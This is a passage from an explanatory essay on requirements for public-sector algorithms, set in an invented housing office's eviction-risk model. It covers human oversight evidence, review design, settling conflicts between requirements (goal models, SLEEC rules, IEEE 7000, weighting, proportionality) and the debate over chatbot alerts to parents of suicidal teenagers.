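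Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the wider research. It argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Policies that assume this protection works create a false sense of security and make suppliers and policymakers less accountable for the harm. If the invented city accepts a poor model because it expects caseworkers to catch the mistakes, the supplier has less reason to improve the model, and a caseworker gets the blame when a family loses its home.

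Public services provide a lot of evidence for this argument. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because they had volume targets.

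These failures had identifiable causes, so they don't establish that oversight can never work. But Green's argument does justify making the city's model meet its capability requirement before anyone reviews a flag. The supplier can't count a caseworker's corrections towards the 300 right flags in every 1,000.

### Newer experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, acting as employers or lenders, to choose one person from each of 12 pairs. The professionals earned more if the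 person they chose had done more sums or repaid more of the loan.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the biased AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Yet they did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one person clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem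 as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is compatible with the biased AI's effect on their choices, since advice that people often ignore can still shift their decisions towards its bias.

A field trial in child protection was more encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children in a Colorado county to two groups. When teams of about five social workers discussed whether to investigate a report, they could see a risk score for children in one group but not in the other. The teams could ignore the score and knew what data it used.

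Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated about the same share of families. A combined index of harm improved slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the change was only just statistically significant. Grimon and Mills also found signs of smaller disparities between groups of children, but only about 4% of the sample was Black.

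The trial compared workers with and without the tool. It could not include a group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but this estimate depends on their modelling.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of an assistant that checks court papers in debt cases where the defendant hasn't responded. For each legal requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation and links to the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it would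 have avoided.

### Why the findings clash

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what reviewers knew that the AI did not. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same facts about each applicant, so a professional who overrode the AI had little basis for doing so except personal preference. In Colorado, the score was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, while the social workers also had the new allegation. Their notes suggest that the score led them to discuss what had changed in the family. The law students could check the assistant's claims against the court papers.

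The participants and tasks also differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether someone would commit another crime. The bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. The results from Allegheny County and Colorado should therefore be more relevant to a housing office, but studies like these are rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as theory or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

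Studies of automation bias can report very different figures because they measure different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical experts examining tissue samples, found automation bias in about 7% of 560 assessments. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The first figure is a share of all assessments and the second is a share of errors, so both could be true of the same group of doctors.

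Agreement rates are even harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with a tool that is usually right. An audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the right people overrode the tool in the right cases.

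### What review does to the numbers

Suppose caseworkers in the invented city review all 1,000 flags before calling anyone, and cancel 40% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 700 | 420 |
| Right flags | 300 | 270 |
| Precision | 30% | 39% |
| Recall | 50% | 45% |

Precision improves because caseworkers cancel a larger share of the wrong flags than of the correct ones. If they cancelled 10% of both kinds, precision would stay at 30% and the city would still lose 30 of the households it had found. The review spares 280 households an unnecessary call but leaves 30 endangered households without one. A report that gave only the rise in precision would omit that loss and make the review look like a clear success.

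Cancelling 310 flags also frees 310 contacts. The city could use them for the next households in the model's ranking, and would make up for the lost 30 if about one in ten of those households was in danger. If it chose 310 unflagged households at random instead, only about five of them would be in danger.

Another option is to cancel a flag only if a second caseworker, who hasn't seen the first one's reasons, agrees. The EDPS calls this kind of double check the "four-eyes principle". If the two caseworkers made their errors independently, they would cancel 112 of the wrong flags (16%) and 3 of the right ones (1%). The city would keep 27 of the 30 households it would otherwise lose, but 168 more households would get an unnecessary call. In practice, both caseworkers would read the same file and make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

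Neither kind of review helps the 300 missed households, because people reviewing flags never see them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which discusses how to check AI in public services, also points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Researchers who study automation bias call this kind of failure an omission error, which happens when people fail to act because the system didn't alert them. Reviewing flags can reduce only commission errors, which happen when people act on a wrong alert.

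To find omission errors, the city could check some unflagged households. Of the 19,000 such households, 300 will lose their home. A random check of 500 would find about eight of these, and only if caseworkers recognised every one. By chance, the check could easily find as few as three or as many as 13, so the city's estimate of the total missed could be anywhere from about 110 to 490. At 30 minutes per household, the check would take 250 hours.

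This is a very inefficient way to help people, but talking to eight missed families could show why the model did not flag them. Perhaps most of them have relatives who quietly pay part of the rent. The EDPS recommends more intensive sampling where the risk is high or the system's output is less certain. The city could choose half of the 500 at random and take the rest from groups it already worries about, such as households with few records or a large rent increase. It should report the two halves separately, since only the random half can support an estimate for all unflagged households.

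### Six minutes or thirty

Reviewing 1,000 flags takes 100 hours at six minutes per flag and 500 hours at 30 minutes. Divided among the ten caseworkers, that is 10 hours each at the faster pace and 50 hours each, more than a working week, at the slower one.

Six minutes is enough to read the score and glance at the rent account. In 30 minutes, a caseworker could also read the recent notes, check whether a payment is on its way and ask a colleague who knows the family. The Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues worked with suggests what can happen when reviews are short. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case, in which they must verify more than a dozen requirements. Of 92 randomly chosen requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers audited.

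The law students without AI rejected more of the defective cases than the court had. They had up to ten minutes and a checklist, so it isn't clear how much the extra time helped. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The longer review could still save staff time overall. Suppose that contacting a household takes two hours, including the follow-up. Cancelling 310 flags then saves 620 hours, more than the 500 hours spent on review. If caseworkers could do equally well in six minutes, the city would save far more time, but there is no evidence that they could. A hurried review that cancelled 10% of all flags would spare only 70 households an unnecessary call, and 30 households that needed a call would not get one.

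The city can find out by giving caseworkers some of last year's files, with the outcomes hidden, and varying the time they have. No tenant would miss a call because of the test. Until the city has the results, planning for 30 minutes is safer.

### Turning the conditions into requirements

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes them as "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". This means the overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough to judge the case, be able to act independently and pay attention, and want to prevent harm. For a housing office, it is more practical to divide these conditions into information, time, skill, authority and motive.

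| Condition | Requirement for the invented city |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the rent account, recent contacts and the age of each record before it shows the flag. It then lists the records that most affected the score, with links to the originals. |
| Time | The city plans an average of 30 minutes for each flag and sets no daily target. |
| Skill | Before using the list, and once a year after that, each caseworker reviews 20 past cases, including some the model got wrong, and then learns the outcomes. |
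| Authority | A caseworker can keep, postpone or cancel a flag without a manager's approval. Each choice takes the same number of steps. |
| Motive | The city never assesses caseworkers on how often they agree with the model. After a serious error, it examines their workload, training and tools before anyone's personal conduct. |

The information requirement is specific because explanations can make oversight worse. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with a model's help. When the model was wrong but gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Worledge and colleagues' assistant instead pointed to evidence the user could check. In the city, "high risk because of payment history" would be a simple, limited explanation. A link to the three missed payments is more useful, because the caseworker might notice that the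 tenant has since paid them.

Warnings about bias may also work better when they are specific. The general warning in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did not stop people from following the biased AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explaining the AI's bias at the moment of decision made outcomes fairer. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that specificity made the difference, but the city could easily add a note such as "The model often misses deaf tenants" to the relevant files.

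The rule about equal steps comes from an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when correcting it took extra effort. If cancelling a flag requires a written reason and keeping it requires only one click, tired caseworkers will tend to keep it. The city should require a short reason for both.

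Formal permission to override a system does not give reviewers enough authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system must not harm a reviewer's career when the organisation measures throughput. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals, who said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The sample was small and all were volunteers, but reviewers in a housing office could make the same choice if their managers talk mainly about recovering rent. The city's guidance should therefore state that reviews are meant to prevent people from losing their homes, and give examples of good reasons to keep a flag and to cancel one.

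Attention is harder to specify, because people struggle to stay alert while monitoring a system that rarely fails in an obvious way. Airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners immediately whether they spotted them. The city could add a few fictional households to the list each month, some with an obvious error in the file, and show caseworkers the answer before anyone makes a call. Caseworkers should know about the practice in advance, and managers should use the results only for training.

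### Supervising the whole system

The senior official who supervises the model needs different information than the caseworkers do. Each month, the official should see how many flags each caseworker cancelled, how cancellations differ between groups of tenants, and what the checks of unflagged households found. If one caseworker cancels 2% of flags and another 60%, at least one of them probably needs help or has misunderstood the task. The official should also follow up cancelled flags a year later, because otherwise nobody would find out which of them were right.

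The official must be able to suspend the model without asking the department that bought it. This is only realistic if caseworkers have another way to choose whom to call. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having permission to intervene and having an intervention that is available and viable in the situation. The city should therefore keep a simple fallback, such as calling households with a court date first, and practise it for a week each year. This would also help caseworkers keep the skills that seem to have protected families in Allegheny County.

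Officials who supervise a system for years may become attached to it. The EDPS discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers can be mistaken or biased. His recommendations include limited terms, decisions by more than one person, and published tests of how well the oversight works. For the city, a two-year term and a yearly external audit would be a reasonable start.

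### Challenges from the people affected

A right to challenge the model can correct errors that no official could see, although the UK survey of benefit claimants suggests that it may not make people more willing to accept the model. The right also works only if people use it, and many won't. In the Los Angeles court, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, even though they can lose part of their wages if they ignore a case. If few tenants complain, the city should not conclude that the model makes few mistakes.

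Wrongly flagged and missed households need different things from the process. A wrongly flagged tenant may want the flag removed and the record behind it corrected. A missed family needs a caseworker, and it should not have to prove that the model was wrong to get one. The city should therefore treat any request for help as a challenge to the missing flag. These requirements would cover both:

- Tenants can challenge a flag, a record or the lack of a call by phone, in person, in writing or through the advice charity. They don't need to know how the model works.
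- An official who took no part in the original decision answers within five working days, or within one if the household has a court date. The answer goes only to the tenant's safe channel.
- The official sees everything the caseworker saw and can correct a record, cancel a flag or assign a caseworker the same day.
- The answer explains in plain language which records the model used, what the official decided and how to take the matter further.
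- No one may use a challenge as a reason to delay repairs, refuse help or end a tenancy.

The official also needs a record of what happened. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that poor traceability makes errors harder to find and correct. For every household, including those the model didn't flag, the city should keep the model version, the data it used and the caseworker's decision for as long as it keeps the system's logs. Otherwise, a family that asks why nobody called could get an answer based on current records, which may differ from the ones the model used.

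Each challenge should also reach the official who supervises the whole system. One tenant's complaint that the office ignored a rent payment may come from a single clerical error, but if five tenants who use the same bank report the same thing, the payment data is probably faulty. The city then needs to check every household that pays through that bank, including those that haven't complained.

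## Settling conflicts between requirements

So far the team in the invented city has assumed that the model can meet all its requirements at once. At least 300 of every 1,000 flags must be right, and the model must not combine rent arrears with medical records. Suppose the supplier tests three versions that each flag 1,000 households.

| Version | Records it uses | Endangered households it finds | Share of flags that are right |
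|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rent accounts, household details, repair dates, health and police records | 300 | 30% |
| B | The same, without health and police records | 270 | 27% |
| C | Rent accounts only | 240 | 24% |

Version A meets the capability requirement but breaks the privacy requirement, while B and C do the opposite. Both requirements are reasonable, and nobody could have been sure they conflicted until the supplier had something to test. The team can find many other conflicts earlier, on paper.

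### Conflicts that disappear on inspection

For *Not All Conflicts Are the Same*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Berntsson Svensson (2024) interviewed 11 practitioners from eight companies in fields such as cars, medical products and telecommunications. They identified ten types of conflict, but how practitioners handled a conflict depended on its cause, and the type made little difference. When requirements were vague or people had misunderstood each other, practitioners talked and rewrote the requirements. When a law, a budget or the hardware made it impossible to meet every requirement in full, they ranked the requirements or weakened one of them. They often put legal requirements first.

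One interviewee described two customers who want the same button in different colours. Both may only need a button that is easier to understand, in which case an icon would satisfy them. The city's team should look for similar cases. A caseworker who asks for health records may only want to know which tenants need a home visit, and tenants can tell the city this themselves without giving a diagnosis.

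Better wording won't settle the conflict between versions A and B, because it won't find 30 more households. The interviews are also less useful here, since the conflicts they cover arose mostly among companies, their customers and their suppliers. Tenants in city housing usually can't go elsewhere if they dislike a compromise, as a company's customers often can.

### Goal models

A goal model is a diagram that links people's aims to the requirements that serve them. The engineer starts with a broad aim, such as fewer people losing their homes, and keeps asking how to achieve it until the answers are tasks for a person or a program. The diagram also shows where a requirement helps one aim and hurts another. The table below shows what part of the city's model might look like.

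| Requirement | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Use health and police records | Finding endangered households | Privacy; tenants' willingness to call the police |
| Send letters that don't mention rent | Keeping tenants safe from an abusive partner | Getting tenants to respond |
| Spend 30 minutes reviewing each flag | Sparing households an unnecessary call | Time for contacting households |
| Keep logs for a year, plus time to complain | Answering a missed family that complains | Storing as little personal data as possible |

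The first row includes a harm that the supplier's test could not measure. If a tenant knows that the housing office sees police records, she might not report a violent partner. She would be less safe, and version A would also lose some of the data that made it more accurate.

A goal model doesn't show how large each effect is, and it contains only the aims someone thought to include. If nobody speaks for former partners, the model will show no conflict involving them.

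Engineers can also use a goal model to decide in advance which aim should give way. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) does this for AI agents that act on their own, such as one that reminds an older person to take medication. It calculates an index of how much the person might regret the agent's persistence. The index is higher when the agent has given more reminders, when responses are slow or unwilling, and when trust is low. In the paper's example, the index is 0.27 after two unanswered reminders and 0.56 after five. At 0.6 the agent has to switch to a more protective approach, and at a higher critical value it gives up the task and calls a human caregiver.

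The advantage is that engineers choose these thresholds before launch, when others can still question them. But the evidence comes mainly from simulations, and the researchers chose the default settings themselves. The index also can't distinguish a resident who is annoyed from one who has collapsed, since neither answers.

### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules describe how a system should respond in particular situations. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), each rule has a default response and may have exceptions, each with a condition and the response that replaces the default when that condition is met. For the invented city, one rule might be: "When the model flags a household, a caseworker phones within five working days, unless the tenant has named a safe channel, in which case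 the caseworker uses that channel."

Writing down the exceptions to a rule makes people think about unusual cases. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives rules for a robot that helps people at home, including a revised rule that restricts emergency calls after a fall. Someone who has only tripped may not want an ambulance, but someone who is unconscious can't ask for one.

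Rules can also contradict each other, and people struggle to notice this in a long list. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks for such problems. In a preliminary study, two engineers and six specialists from fields such as law, medicine and ethics wrote 233 rules, in which the tool found 40 problems. The participants found writing the rules difficult and slow, partly because this version of the tool did not warn them about basic errors such as forgetting to define an event. The panel was unusually broad, but its members took part as professionals, not as people who would have to live with the system.

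### A patient who limits consent

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) combines goal models with SLEEC rules. Its example is a network of sensors on a patient's body that sends measurements to a central hub, which looks for signs of an emergency. The patient can agree to full tracking or to tracking of only some vital signs, and can change this choice later.

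The engineers first draw a goal model with three kinds of goals. Functional goals cover what the system does, such as monitoring vital signs. Normative goals cover values, such as respecting the patient's consent. Adaptation goals cover how the system changes when circumstances do. A program then translates the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules. Two of the resulting rules, in plain words, are:

- When outdoor tracking starts, the system must be carrying it out within 300 seconds.
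- When the system has switched to partial tracking, it must not carry out outdoor tracking.

Each rule makes sense alone, but the two can conflict. Suppose a patient goes for a walk at 10:00, so tracking must start by 10:05. At 10:01, before tracking has started, the patient limits consent and the system switches to partial tracking, which leaves it unable to obey both rules.

The tool finds such cases by treating the rules as logical constraints. It searches for a situation in which one rule applies and another forbids the response that the first requires. It then reports the situation and both rules, and the engineers can trace the rules back to their goals, which here are monitoring the patient and adjusting to the patient's consent. The tool can also find a rule that nobody could follow without breaking another.

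Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then met to settle the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system, so the three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it. They also removed the rule against outdoor tracking. The sensors would therefore still record outdoors, even for a patient who had limited their consent.

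This is a poor outcome for the patient, who was deciding both what the system may measure and who may see the results. Thorough anonymisation could also defeat the system's purpose, because the hub might detect a heart problem without knowing whose it was. No patient took part in the meeting. A patient might have asked why the engineers couldn't redesign the sensors, or why patients couldn't take them off.

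Silva Junior and colleagues present this as a preliminary evaluation, and it shows that the tool can find a real conflict and explain it clearly. But they had already divided values into "hard ethics", such as safety, which nobody may trade away, and "soft ethics", including privacy and autonomy, which people may balance against other aims. This made the patient's refusal negotiable before the meeting began. In the EU, a person can withdraw consent at any time, so a hospital that relies on consent would have to treat that refusal as a hard limit.

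### From values to requirements with IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, an engineering standard from 2021, starts before anyone has written a requirement. It took five years to develop and became an ISO standard in 2022. Value-based engineering, the main method for applying it, has three steps.

1. The team explores the planned system and its setting, including who has a stake in it, whether it is legally and ethically feasible, and how much control the organisation has over its partners.
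2. The team looks for effects on people's values from several moral perspectives. It considers benefits and harms to direct and indirect stakeholders, effects on people's character, duties, and the local culture. It groups the effects by value and ranks the groups.
3. The team turns the ranked values into ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. A risk analysis, more detailed for high-risk systems, then produces specific system requirements.

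In the invented city, one value might be safety at home. An ethical value requirement would be that nobody else in the household can learn from the office that a tenant has asked for help. This leads to a system requirement that letters never mention earlier calls. If someone later wants to change the wording of the letters, the team can trace the current wording back to the reason for it.

Different perspectives can reveal different problems. A list of benefits and harms would probably include the missed households. Thinking about character might make the team worry that caseworkers who follow a list will become less attentive to tenants who walk into the office. Thinking about duties raises the question of whether a housing office should ever use something a tenant told a doctor in confidence.

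There is little evidence on the standard's use. The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would use value-based engineering to improve its online portal for residents. Other reported uses include a training provider's business software and an ethical assessment of cultured meat. There are also some academic case studies, and organisations don't always announce when they use the method. None of this shows whether teams that follow the standard build less harmful systems than teams that don't. The standard also requires a ranking of values, and people can disagree about the ranking as strongly as about versions A, B and C.

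### Adding up weighted scores

The most familiar way to choose is to score each version on each aim, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Suppose the team scores each version's capability by comparing the number of households it finds with the 300 that version A finds, and agrees on rough privacy scores. These scores are only illustrative.

| Version | Capability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
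| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If capability has weight *w* and privacy has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 0.2 + 0.8*w* for A, 0.6 + 0.3*w* for B and 0.9 − 0.1*w* for C. C scores highest if *w* is below 0.75, B if it is between 0.75 and 0.80, and A if it is above 0.80.

This shows what a choice implies. Anyone who prefers A has to give capability more than four times the weight of privacy. A head of housing who wants A but says that both matter equally would need to explain the inconsistency.

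However, the result depends heavily on small judgements. If the team had given B a privacy score of 0.5 instead of 0.6, B would not win at any weight. Measuring capability differently could also change the winner, even though the versions would be the same. If the team had measured it as a share of all 600 endangered households, the capability scores would be 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. C would then win up to a weight of about 0.86, and A only above about 0.89.

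Weights also let a large enough gain in one place make up for any harm elsewhere. Rating each right separately avoids this problem. It also helps to look at the quantities behind the scores. Moving from B to A means opening the health and police records of all 20,000 households to find 30 more that are in danger, or about 667 households' records opened for each extra one found. If caseworkers can save the homes of only half the households they find, that rises to about 1,333 for each home saved.

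This ratio doesn't settle the matter either. Moving from C to B also finds 30 more households by using further records on all 20,000, so the ratio is again 667. But a repair date reveals much less about a person than a psychiatric admission or a report of domestic violence does.

### Setting hard limits first

The team can instead remove every version that breaks a hard limit, and use weights only to compare the rest. A hard limit on health and police records removes A, whatever the weights. B then wins if capability's weight is above 0.75, and C wins if it is below.

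Hard limits protect people whose losses would otherwise be hidden in a total. They are also easy to check and hard to weaken under pressure. A supplier can't get around the limit by offering a version next year that finds 310 households.

Hard limits also have drawbacks. The 30 households that only A would have found may lose their homes, and the city should admit this openly. Whoever chose the limit also had to weigh these interests, perhaps with less discussion than a table of scores would have received. If the city treats both 300 right flags and the ban on health records as hard limits, no version meets both. Hard limits therefore make most sense where the law requires them or where a harm would be severe and irreversible. The 300 flags were a target, so the city can lower the number to 270 or 240, as long as it publicly explains why.

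### The proportionality test

European courts often use a proportionality test to decide whether a public body may interfere with a right. The measure must have a legitimate aim, and it must also be:

- suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim
- necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well
- not excessive, meaning that the benefit justifies the interference

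In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare and tax fraud. The court found that the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting private life.

Version A has a legitimate aim and is suitable, since it finds 30 more households in danger than version B, but it is less clearly necessary. Each caseworker can contact 100 households, so three more caseworkers could contact the next 300 on version B's list. If one in ten of those households is in danger, the caseworkers would also find 30 more, without opening anybody's health or police records. The city would then be choosing between using those records and paying three salaries, which is a much clearer choice than one between capability and privacy.

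The same reasoning could count against B, because extra caseworkers would also help version C. The last part of the test distinguishes them better. Opening 20,000 households' health and police records to find 30 more seems excessive. Using their repair dates might not be, provided tenants know about it and don't stop reporting repairs.

The test's main strength is that it makes the city look for alternatives before it weighs anything. Its main weakness is that the result depends on how the city words its aim. If the aim is "to find 300 households with ten caseworkers", version A is necessary by definition. The last part of the test is also a judgement, and two reasonable judges could disagree.

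### Negotiation

In a negotiation, the people concerned can change the options as well as choose among them. Tenants might let the city use repair dates if it promises never to use the text of a repair request. The advice charity might offer to refer families directly, which could find some of the missing 30 without new data.

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, recommend workshops or scenario discussions in which people compare how alternative designs would behave. They also want teams to document which values they put first, what they compromised on, and how these choices relate to each group's views. They based these recommendations on an analysis of existing methods and did not test whether they lead to better decisions.

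Herrmann and colleagues also criticise "value dams and flows", a method from value sensitive design, for aggregating people's answers without accounting for differences in power. A value dam is a feature that some people strongly oppose, even if they are few, and a value flow is one that many people favour. The team tries to avoid the dams and include the flows. The criticism seems only partly fair, because a value dam gives a small group with a strong objection more influence than a majority vote would. But the method can't help people whom nobody asked, and it would give a landlord's strong objection the same weight as a tenant's.

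The main problem with negotiation is unequal power. In the meeting about the body sensors, only the engineer knew what the hardware could do, and no one there had to wear it. Tenants negotiating with the city need an adviser who understands the model and does not work for the city or the supplier.

### Who should decide

These approaches work best together. The city can remove whatever breaks the law or a hard limit, use the proportionality test to look for less intrusive alternatives, and negotiate over what is left. Weights are then useful as a check. If the group chooses C but its stated weights favour A, either the weights or the choice needs another look.

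Requirements engineers should prepare the options and calculate their effects, but not make the final choice. They have no special authority to decide whether 30 households' homes justify opening everybody's health records, which is a political question. The supplier should provide information but have no vote, because it may earn more from a more complex version. In the invented city, it seems right for the elected council to set the hard limits in public and for the head of housing to choose among the versions that meet them.

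Giving tenants the whole decision would not resolve the conflict, because it is partly between tenants. All 20,000 households would lose privacy, and only 30 more would get a call. In a vote, the majority could easily ignore those 30, who don't know who they are and can't organise. The advice charity should therefore speak for families who have lost a home, and somebody else should speak for tenants who fear exposure. If either representative still objects at the end, the council should receive the objection in that person's own words.

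The record of the decision should include the rejected options, the reasons, the objections and a date for reviewing the decision. A later team that disagrees with it can then check whether the facts have changed since it was made.

### Chatbots that alert parents

Companies that make chatbots face a similar conflict when a teenager writes about suicide. The teenager may have confided in the chatbot because nobody else would find out, but a parent who knows may be able to prevent a death. Silva Junior and colleagues describe a similar conflict between two rules for their patient. One requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks to stop monitoring while at high risk, and the other blocks the notification if the patient asks for privacy and hasn't agreed to the caregiver being notified.

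In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), acknowledged that the company's principles conflict. He argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. For teenagers, however, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom, because the technology is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

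OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), published two weeks later, explained how the alerts would work. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepted some false alarms because it considered staying silent worse, and it promised to share only what parents need to protect the teenager. Parents get alerts only if their account is linked to the teenager's, and both have to opt in, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version with stronger protections for users OpenAI identifies as under 18, along with new alerts about eating disorders.

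Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Before any alert goes out, people review every conversation that the software flags. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still alerts the parent. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem at imminent risk of suicide. In the previous year, it made over 19,000 such referrals about posts on its platforms, but that number doesn't show how many of the people were in danger.

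### What the critics found

The most detailed criticism is that the alerts often don't arrive. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that had advised OpenAI on its parental controls. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. It called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe.

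Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that, in the same assessment, psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. A message can justify a helpline number without justifying a call to a parent, so the two alerts sent don't show that the system missed 249 others. The absence of alerts on the new accounts is stronger evidence that the system missed some, since some of those conversations lasted up to an hour.

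OpenAI replied that much of the testing was done before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking two accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity. It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The institute also discloses that some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates. OpenAI could settle the dispute fairly easily by letting outsiders test accounts that both sides agree are fully linked.

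Other experts object to the launch itself. They say OpenAI has to prove it can be trusted before products like ChatGPT for Teens are accepted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

Even an alert that arrives could cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent is violent, or may fear that their parents will throw them out for being gay. Putting safety ahead of privacy doesn't settle such a case, because the teenager's safety depends on privacy. OpenAI's identity checks help keep strangers from linking to a teenager's account, but a real parent can also be dangerous. The company's announcement of the alerts doesn't mention what reviewers should do in that situation.

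The policy's default might be written as a SLEEC rule: "When a reviewer sees signs of acute distress, the company alerts the parent within an hour." This makes it easy to see that the policy lacks an exception for a teenager who seems afraid of that parent. If the exception simply cancelled the alert, a suicidal teenager could avoid every alert by claiming to be afraid. Sending the alert to someone else, such as a child protection service, would be safer, but the company would need an agreement with such a service in every country where it sends alerts.

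Alerts might also discourage teenagers from talking about suicide at all, or lead them to use an account their parents don't know about. The institute found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13. Nobody can judge the policy properly without knowing how many alerts were justified, what happened to the teenagers afterwards, and how many stopped confiding in anyone.

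In late 2026, companies are extending the alerts despite these doubts. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would also notify linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence. Meta's alerts about conversations started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta extended its alerts about searches to Facebook in October. Google's Gemini had no such alerts in early November, but *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that Google appeared to be building them.

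### Deciding not to build

Sometimes no version of a system is acceptable, and the requirements work should end in a decision not to build it. One principle of value-based engineering is a willingness to give up an investment. Affected people may also ask for a project to be dropped, as a council representing welfare recipients did when it advised Amsterdam to stop its welfare model.

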